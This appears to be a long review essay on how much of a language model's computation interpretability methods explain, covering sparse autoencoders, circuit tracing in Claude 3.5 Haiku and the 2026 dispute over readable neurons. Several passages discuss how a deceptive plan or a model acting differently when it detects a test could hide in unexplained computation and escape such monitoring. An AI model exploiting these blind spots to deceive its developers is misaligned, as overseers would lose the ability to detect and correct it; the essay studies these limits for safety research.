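OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. If the compute needed kept growing with the number of features as it did for GPT-4's autoencoders, going from 16 million features to a billion would take about 900 times as much, and going to a trillion about 80 million times as much. This helps explain why Templeton and colleagues thought the methods of 2024 could never find every feature with a practical amount of compute.

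However, a dictionary can represent something without having a specific feature for it. For example, a dictionary with no feature for New York City could represent it by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. The 60% is therefore a low estimate of what the dictionary captures about London.

A deeper problem with using a list of concepts as the denominator is that there may be no fixed number of concepts to find. Features split as dictionaries grow. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Any list that researchers write in advance also contains only concepts that people already have names for, so it would miss a concept that only the model uses. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their own test, which used 61 classification tasks, relies on strong assumptions about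 which features are natural.

### Tracing single prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary that had every concept would still not show how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

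The team began by training a cross-layer transcoder. It differs from an ordinary transcoder in that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

**ŷ**_ℓ = **W**_(1→ℓ) **a**_1 + **W**_(2→ℓ) **a**_2 + … + **W**_(ℓ→ℓ) **a**_ℓ

Here **ŷ**_ℓ is the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ, **a**_j contains the strengths of the features at layer j, and **W**_(j→ℓ) contains the directions that those features write at layer ℓ. A model often repeats and amplifies a concept over many layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of that with a single feature, which makes chains shorter. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on the average token, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

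Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLPs gives what the team called a replacement model. It can run by itself, but its mistakes accumulate from layer to layer. In a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. (The team had left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.)

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore built a corrected version, the "local" replacement model. They measured the gap between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it at every layer and token, and added each gap back as a fixed error term. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, at their values from the original run. Goodfire, an interpretability company that replicated the method, explains that the full replacement model relies on the transcoder's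 outputs alone, while the local one preserves the original MLP outputs. The local model's output on that prompt matches the real model's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the computation has been understood, since the error terms supply whatever the features missed.

With attention fixed, a feature s with strength a_s influences a feature t by a_s w_st, where w_st is the weight of the connection from s to t. This product is the edge from s to t in the graph, and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. Some of those edges come from error terms, which influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches an error term stops there.

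Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers kept only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removed nine-tenths of the nodes and lost about 20% of the explained behaviour. Smaller graphs are easier to read but explain less. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. The researchers then read the remaining features, grouped similar ones by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

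One of the test prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the answer, Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. So the model reasoned in two steps, although the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

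#### How complete the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues scored their graphs in two ways. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced through features all the way back to the prompt. A representative graph from a dictionary of 10 million features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. You would expect a gap of about this size, because if 80% of the influence is accounted for at each step, only 64% is accounted for after two steps.

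These scores leave out attention, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless". In their example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer B to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but omitted the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. The team had to find "correct answer" features by hand and could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. The Chinchilla study of 2023 directly examined the attention heads that pick out the right letter, so on this kind of question the older method covers something that the newer one doesn't.

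Error terms also kept the team from tracing why Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software. The request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The researchers thought this unsurprising because the transcoder had been trained on little text like it.

Lindsey and colleagues said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the most quoted coverage figure for the method, and it is easy to misuse. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they chose the prompts rather than sampling what people ask Claude. They also said that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and Anthropic told the public that the method reveals "a part of what happens" inside Claude. The share of the computation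 explained is therefore well below a quarter.

On the other hand, much of what the graphs omit may be uninteresting. On an addition problem, many active features represent only that the text is about numbers, or that the answer should be a number. The model relies on these features, and any measure of coverage includes them, but they don't help explain how it gets the right sum. The team left such features out of its simplified diagrams on purpose, so it chose not to score the diagrams for coverage. A diagram could account for a small share of the influence and still contain the step that researchers wanted to understand.

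Coverage scores also don't measure whether the explanation is correct. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model, these transcoders can match the model's behaviour while representing its chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct its "dark matter". What this consists of matters for the coverage reading. If it consists of rare concepts like the missing boroughs, larger dictionaries will eventually capture them and coverage depends on how much money is spent, but if it is something else, spending more might not help.

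*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an autoencoder's error into a part that a linear function of the original activations can predict and a part that it can't. Features the autoencoder hasn't learned should appear mostly in the linear part, roughly because features are directions in the activations. The size of the nonlinear part was harder to predict from the activations, which, according to the paper, suggests that this part may contain fewer unlearned features.

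The study also trained a new autoencoder on each of the two parts, using the errors of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 features. The autoencoder for the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features. The dictionary and the model were both small, and the difference was one of degree. But the result is consistent with the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, which also suggests that adding more features wouldn't capture everything.

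Some of the error probably comes from the autoencoder itself. Templeton and colleagues believed that the shrinking of feature strengths, the side effect that TopK was meant to remove, did significant harm regardless of the number of features. Other causes would be harder to fix. The team suspected that large models spread many features over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer would capture only part of them. It also thought that some concepts might be surfaces with several dimensions rather than single directions.

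### Whether safety needs near-complete coverage

Some people who hope interpretability will catch dangers that tests miss conclude that it would need to explain nearly all of a model's computation. A model is safe only if nothing in it is dangerous, and the dangerous computation could be in whatever part remains unexplained. Explaining 90% of the model wouldn't reveal a plan to deceive its developers if that plan were in the other 10%.

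Lindsey and colleagues accept most of this argument about their own method. They think the method is very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, and they call the remaining gaps unacceptably large for anyone who wants to guarantee that a powerful model is under control. If the method found no problem in a model, they write, that would be only modest evidence that there was none.

A little arithmetic shows how modest. Suppose that a developer gives a model a probability p of having some dangerous mechanism, and that an examination would find such a mechanism with probability d if it existed. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a clean result is

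p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 10% and d is 25%, a clean result lowers the probability only to 7.7%. If d is 95%, it falls to about 0.6%. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

Nobody knows d for a real model, and we can't infer it from a coverage score, because the gaps aren't random. Dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts, and transcoders do badly on strange inputs like the scrambled request for malware. So they would probably miss a dangerous tendency that training barely exercised, or one that appears only in response to unusual prompts. There is some evidence the other way. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained without images or chat-formatted dialogue, but their features responded sensibly to both, and they included a feature for biological weapons.

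One reply is that a particular question about a model can be answered without explaining the whole model. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, it agreed, although a transformer can't delete something from its own context. A feature for internal conflict, from the smallest of the team's three dictionaries, was active just before the response. When they raised that one feature to twice its highest observed value, Sonnet repeated the word and wrote that it couldn't really forget it.

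Coverage can also be high for a narrow question but tiny for the model as a whole. The Chinchilla team did not examine most of the model, but its 45 components accounted for most of the one step it studied. For a targeted question, coverage is measured against the behaviour that the researchers want to explain. Lindsey and colleagues note that once researchers know what to look for, something as simple as a probe may be enough to test for it.

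I don't think either side can win this argument in general, because they are asking for different kinds of conclusion. -->

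## The 2026 dispute over whether most neurons are readable

Most of the coverage scores so far come from dictionaries, which researchers turned to after largely giving up on reading neurons directly. One reason was the belief that neurons mix unrelated meanings. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives two others: a list of neurons has no stated threshold, and readings from one study didn't carry over to the next. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputes the belief about mixed meanings, which he had earlier helped to establish. He argues that people can read most neurons in modern language models, so researchers can study a network without training a dictionary first.

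The essay's best-known figure is that about 90% of the units he audited have one main function. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 9,000, which suggests that they measure different things.

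### The cat-and-car neuron

Much of the essay concerns InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and it became a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. When Cammarata looked at the images again, he decided within seconds that the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table. It does not respond to a dobermann's face, and round shapes lower its activation.

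The extra cases are decent evidence, because the label "cats and cars" predicts none of them. But the old description wasn't false. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

This style of explanation is unreliable because a determined reader can find a common thread in almost any list. Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to the essay, gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and notes that Italy produces all of them. A reader who accepts explanations like that will classify very few neurons as arbitrary.

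A better explanation makes a prediction that could fail. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example from the essay. In a frontier language model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr", but also to web addresses in Base64 (a code that turns data into letters and digits) and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

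Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that he and Chris Olah, a founder of the field, had used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read back out. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a different circuit in which later neurons do read back a feature stored this way.

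### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and grows offshoots from it during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron finds two triggers that seem unrelated. Recursive generalization groups patterns because the network has learned a similarity between them, whereas superposition groups them because they are unrelated and rarely interfere.

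The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a network with fewer neurons should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had broader neurons instead. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. He blames the original network's incoherent last layer on its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

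This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which no modern network had more understandable units than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). Their prediction test set a stricter standard than judging a neuron easy to interpret, but it compared whole networks, while Cammarata's most striking improvement is in one layer. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence from AlexNet, an even older image network. Its user study favoured principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, over individual neurons. Cammarata could reply that he would expect the worst neurons in old architectures.

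Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as the single-neuron toy model of Bricken and colleagues showed. A network with few features can also have polysemantic neurons if its features lie along directions between the neurons, a point for which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. So Cammarata could be right that superposition didn't cause the famous examples, and a dictionary might still be easier to read than neurons, depending on what the neurons in language models look like.

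### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as two "poles", because activations in models of this design can go well below zero and the two signs can have different functions. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related functions, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

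The first figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron in the essay responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose its activation is 10 on the Titanic, 3 on other voyages and 1 on steam engines. An auditor who ignores activations below 5 sees a Titanic neuron. An auditor with a cutoff of 2 sees a neuron for voyages, and one with a cutoff of 0.5 has to decide whether voyages and steam engines are one thing.

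Cammarata acknowledges this. He says the share also varies with a neuron's depth in the network and with what the auditor considers "one thing", and he included an overall score only because early readers felt lost without one. In some small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures if he counted only strong activations. His tool also made mistakes in the other direction. It marked the Titanic neuron as having unrelated functions because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". He calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

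According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". More examples would not easily answer his objection, because he and Cammarata can look at the same neuron and count its meanings differently.

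### Why the 1.7% and the 90% are not comparable

Many readers compared the 90% with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. That project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron, then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The 90% comes from a different model and better tools. It counts poles instead of neurons, and its test is a judgement about whether each pole has one main job. Mowshowitz, who thinks well of the essay, also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

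Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. So most of the increase, 68 of 88 points, appeared without any change in the model.

So the increase can't be mainly due to modern models being cleaner, which leaves better tools and an easier test. A neuron can pass the new test and fail the old one. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump whose weak activations include MAGA hats and people connected with him. It clearly has one main function, but someone who predicted its activations from the label "Trump" would get many of the weaker ones wrong. Applying the 2023 scoring method to the new explanations would show how much of the increase comes from the tools.

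Ordinary neurons still score poorly on an automated test in *Sparse Transformer* (2026). The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 random neurons, then use the description to separate ten passages on which the neuron was active from ten on which it was inactive. In a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, the average accuracy was 0.866. That was 43% higher than in an ordinary network with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary network scored about 0.61, where guessing would get 0.5. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and part of Cammarata's argument is that weak tools understate how readable neurons are.

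### How few neurons a model needs

The argument over weak activations would matter less if models hardly used them. Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's companion paper, released in November 2026. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the method keeps the most strongly activated neurons in each layer on each token, sets the others to zero, and measures how much the loss rises. The Goodfire team ran it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the loss by only 2.9%.

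A small rise in loss can hide a large drop in ability, as it did with GPT-4's autoencoder. If loss falls as training compute to the power −0.05, the same illustrative assumption as before, then

C_pruned / C_model = 1.029^(−20) ≈ 0.56

The pruned model performs like one trained with about 56% of the compute, compared with 10% for GPT-4's autoencoder, even though the pruning affected every layer at once. The higher figure doesn't mean the model is easier to understand, because pruning, unlike an autoencoder, leaves the surviving neurons exactly as they were. If the team had kept every neuron, the model would have lost no performance and been no easier to understand. The test shows that weak activations contribute fairly little to the average prediction, which supports Cammarata's case for judging neurons by their strong activations, but it doesn't show that anyone can read those strong activations.

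The 7.8% also leaves out one expert that the team didn't prune, which processes every token. If that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, according to inneratom-ai. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

#### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, had already found that neurons work well for tracing particular behaviours. They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", which a model should continue with "like" and not "likes". They ranked the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. Their score for a circuit was

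faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, and m_empty is that preference when every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. They also did the reverse and removed only the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit contains everything relevant. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, out of more than 450,000 in the model.

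Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. Earlier researchers had thought neurons were much worse, mainly because they measured the MLP's output, after the MLP had mixed the neurons back into the residual stream. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's test of naming the capital of a given city's state. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Because they traced the model's own neurons, they avoided the error terms that had blocked some of Anthropic's traces.

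Dictionaries may also have been recovering individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". For the typical such feature, a single neuron's activation predicts whether the feature is active with an AUC of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports Cammarata's claim that neurons are a reasonable place to start, but it also suggests that recent work on dictionaries was less misguided than his essay implies.

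#### The trend across 23 models

The companion paper's sparsity figures all come from one model. The post by inneratom-ai reports the same test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures the share of neurons each model must keep on a token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high.

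| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

Although the falling share supports the view that large models are cleaner, the rising number matters more for the coverage reading, and it supports the view that they are harder to explain. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons on a single token. If researchers failed to understand 3% of them, about the share that Cammarata reports for Qwen3-32B, they would be missing about 8,600 neurons.

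In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how clean the neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. These neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, which means that much of their apparent cleanness comes from the sorting. Goodfire's test model may differ because its router depends much less on which token it receives, but inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on it. All of these results come from a little-known author's first post on the forum LessWrong and need replication. The author plans to test the 90% claim directly.

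### Why labelled neurons are not an explained computation

Suppose that every label in the audit were correct. A label says when a neuron is active, but not what later neurons do with it. Imagine two neurons, a and b, each with a value of 0 or 1. Neuron a detects that the user is asking about network security, and b detects that the conversation looks like a test. A later neuron could compute either of these:

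ReLU(a + b − 1)  or  ReLU(a − b)

The first is active only when the user asks about security in what looks like a test, and the second only when the user asks about security in what doesn't look like a test. A safety researcher would worry about the second. The labels for a and b are the same in both cases, so someone has to examine the connections to tell the two models apart.

Nanda makes a similar point about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but if it is active together with one for socks, the pair could be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately silly because neither label would give anyone a reason to check that pair. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on one token form about 41 billion pairs. The audit also covers only MLP neurons, so it leaves out attention, which moves information between tokens.

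Long computations make the problem worse. If a computation takes 20 steps and researchers understand each one with an independent probability of 0.9, they understand the whole chain with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12% of the time. With Cammarata's more generous figure of 97%, the result is 54%. A choice of threshold that seems minor for one neuron therefore decides whether researchers can follow most 20-step chains or only about one in eight.

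Cammarata would probably reject the assumption of independence. He argues that understanding compounds, as it does in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. Neurons that resist explanation on their own might then become clear from their connections. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. His argument does answer the arithmetic, but it is still a prediction. The failures could also cluster in the rare and complicated computations that a safety researcher most needs to follow.

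He does accept that labels aren't the goal. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he says he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which instructions run next. On that view, the useful question is what a neuron lets through and what it blocks. Arora and colleagues have begun to answer that question by finding circuits for subject-verb agreement and state capitals, both very simple tasks for a modern model.

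### What the two figures measure

Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles in one open model that seem to have one main function, judging mostly by their strong activations. Each pole counts equally, whether or not the model relies on it. Hilton's "less than 0.01%" refers to the inner workings of top models as a whole. Newsroom America gives no calculation for that figure, and there is no agreed total to measure against, so it is better read as a judgement of how little researchers can explain than as a measurement.

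Both figures can be right. If we again assume that steps are independent, researchers who understood 90% of steps would understand every step in a chain of 88 less than 0.01% of the time. Hilton almost certainly didn't get his number this way, but the example shows that a high score for units is weak evidence that researchers understand long computations.

Chris Potts of Stanford University, who published an account of skeptical views in 2025, called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata himself calls it a hypothesis, so the two disagree mainly about whether readable neurons make the remaining work easier. Leo Gao, whose team trained the autoencoders for GPT-4, seems to have been less critical. A social media post that Mowshowitz quotes lists him among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was "fine".

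Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far, that the finding is not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. This open question matters for coverage because combinations could account for most of the unexplained computation. His essay weakens the argument that near-complete coverage is impossible because networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. The 90% figure does not measure coverage, and nobody has shown what share of Qwen3-32B's behaviour a person could predict from the labels.

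## Whether the explanations are true and beat simpler tools

A label on a neuron or a feature is a guess about what the model is doing, and it may be wrong. Even a correct label is of limited use if researchers could have learned the same thing with a simpler method. So a result shouldn't carry much weight, under any reading of "scaling", unless the explanation is faithful and the method does something a simpler one can't.

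If a company extracts a million features from a frontier model, but features extracted after scrambling the model's weights would look just as convincing, the method has run at frontier scale without revealing much about the model. An explanation of 90% of a model also doesn't count as coverage if it is wrong. And if a feature leads a developer to delay a release, but a simple probe would have given the same warning, the more complex method made no difference to the decision.

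### Predicting what a feature responds to

In the usual test, one language model writes a label for a feature, and a second uses the label to predict how the feature behaves on new passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the second model predicts the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the second model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and the second model judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing.

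Such tests can pass a bad label. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of including neither. The label "Socrates" would then seem to make no mistakes.

Averaging over features can also hide that the most important ones are unreadable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an extreme hypothetical example, in which a layer with 2,000 activations has a dictionary of 16,000 features. Each of 14,000 features tracks one pair of adjacent words, while the other 2,000 reproduce the layer's activations and mean nothing to a reader. A random sample would suggest that 87.5% of the dictionary is readable, although the unreadable features do nearly all of the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang found a milder version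 of this in real dictionaries, where the features that contributed the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable than the rest and more often near-duplicates.

### Names taken from the strongest examples

Researchers usually name a feature after the passages on which it is most active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, from 0 for text irrelevant to the bridge to 3 for a clear match. The strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on text about other tourist attractions or similar bridges. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from Anthropic's graph that high activations make up less than 10% of the total, and that the median passage on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge.

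How much a feature's weak activations on unrelated text matter depends on its use. Someone who wants to turn the feature up and watch the effect needs only its strong activations to fit the explanation. Using it as an alarm is harder. If a developer shut a system down whenever its code-error feature became active, the weak activations would cause constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

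Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour, and that very weak ones may not mean much. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a cutoff, as Cammarata's 90% does.

Anthropic's researchers also had trouble measuring how reliably the feature responds when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature was the most active one every time. That is encouraging, but these are about the most typical sentences on the subject. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests an easy improvement: search a large body of text for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and record how often the feature responds.

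### Changing a feature and watching the output

A feature can pass every prediction test without the model ever using it, so researchers also intervene. The edit needs some care. If they replace the activation vector with an edited reconstruction, they also delete everything the dictionary failed to capture, and that damage may be what changes the output. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give an edit that avoids this. For a single feature it is

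**x**′ = **x** + (f′ − f) **d**

where f is the feature's actual strength, f′ is the strength the researchers choose, and **d** is the feature's direction. The rest of **x** stays as it was, including the part that the dictionary can't explain.

Even a clean edit can work for the wrong reason, as Makelov and colleagues showed in a 2024 example that the survey discusses. In a simplified version, a layer has two activations. The first is 1 when the text mentions the bridge and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, although changing it would affect later layers. If a researcher adds the direction (1, 1) on a text about something else, the second activation rises to 1 and the output changes. The direction also predicts mentions of the bridge, because the first activation tracks them. It therefore looks like a bridge feature that drives the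 output, although the unedited model never uses it that way.

The opposite error is also possible. If a model has two routes to an answer, switching off a feature on one route may change nothing, even though the model normally relies on that feature.

When editing a feature has the predicted effect, Lamsiyah and colleagues count that as moderate evidence that the feature plays a role in the model's mechanism. For stronger evidence, they want researchers to control for reconstruction error and test whether some other pathway could explain the effect.

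### Random networks

A high score for an explanation is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless explanation would score. Heap and colleagues took open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, so the resulting networks had learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on these networks' activations and had a language model label the features. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models.

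A random network still gives the word "Tuesday" roughly the same vector whenever it occurs, so an autoencoder can find a Tuesday feature, and the label will predict its activations well. When the researchers removed this consistency by feeding the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, the scores fell nearly to chance. The scores also did not reflect a difference in later layers, where the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would, while the random networks' features still responded to one or a few.

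Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison on their one-layer model in 2023, and their scores did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in the larger ones. This complicates the size reading, because a check that worked on toy models may work less well on big ones.

The objection from random networks doesn't undermine the best features from Claude 3 Sonnet, because nothing in a random network would make it respond similarly to the Korean and English names of a bridge, let alone a photograph of it. The objection applies more strongly to the average score for randomly chosen features.

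### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the network. They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true directions. They mixed 3,200 directions into vectors of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK design, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, recovered 43%. This suggests that explaining at least 65% of the variance, as Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries did, is weak evidence that their features are the right ones.

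The team then trained autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In some, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90) and single-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on editing facts such as which country Paris is in (0.73 against 0.72).

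A similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning, so the result is less damning than it sounds. The layer has 2,304 activations, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with one learned from the data, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the team fixed the directions completely, one design's variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and another's editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore improves both of these scores, but it barely improves single-feature probing. At one setting, the autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70 on probing, the same as the ordinary one, presumably because a few of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

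Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. A new design that clearly beat the random versions would have better evidence than most current designs.

### Different runs and unreliable benchmarks

If an autoencoder found the features a model really has, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Korznikov and colleagues cite this result among the method's known problems. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a rougher check on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic had listed 22 safety-related features from its smallest autoencoder, and only seven could be matched to features in the largest. The missing ones included features for betrayal and for spying on someone. Some of the missing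 features may have split into narrower ones in the larger autoencoder.

Two runs that disagree could both be finding real features, if the layer has far more features than a dictionary has room for. But then it is partly luck whether a given run includes the feature for a dangerous tendency.

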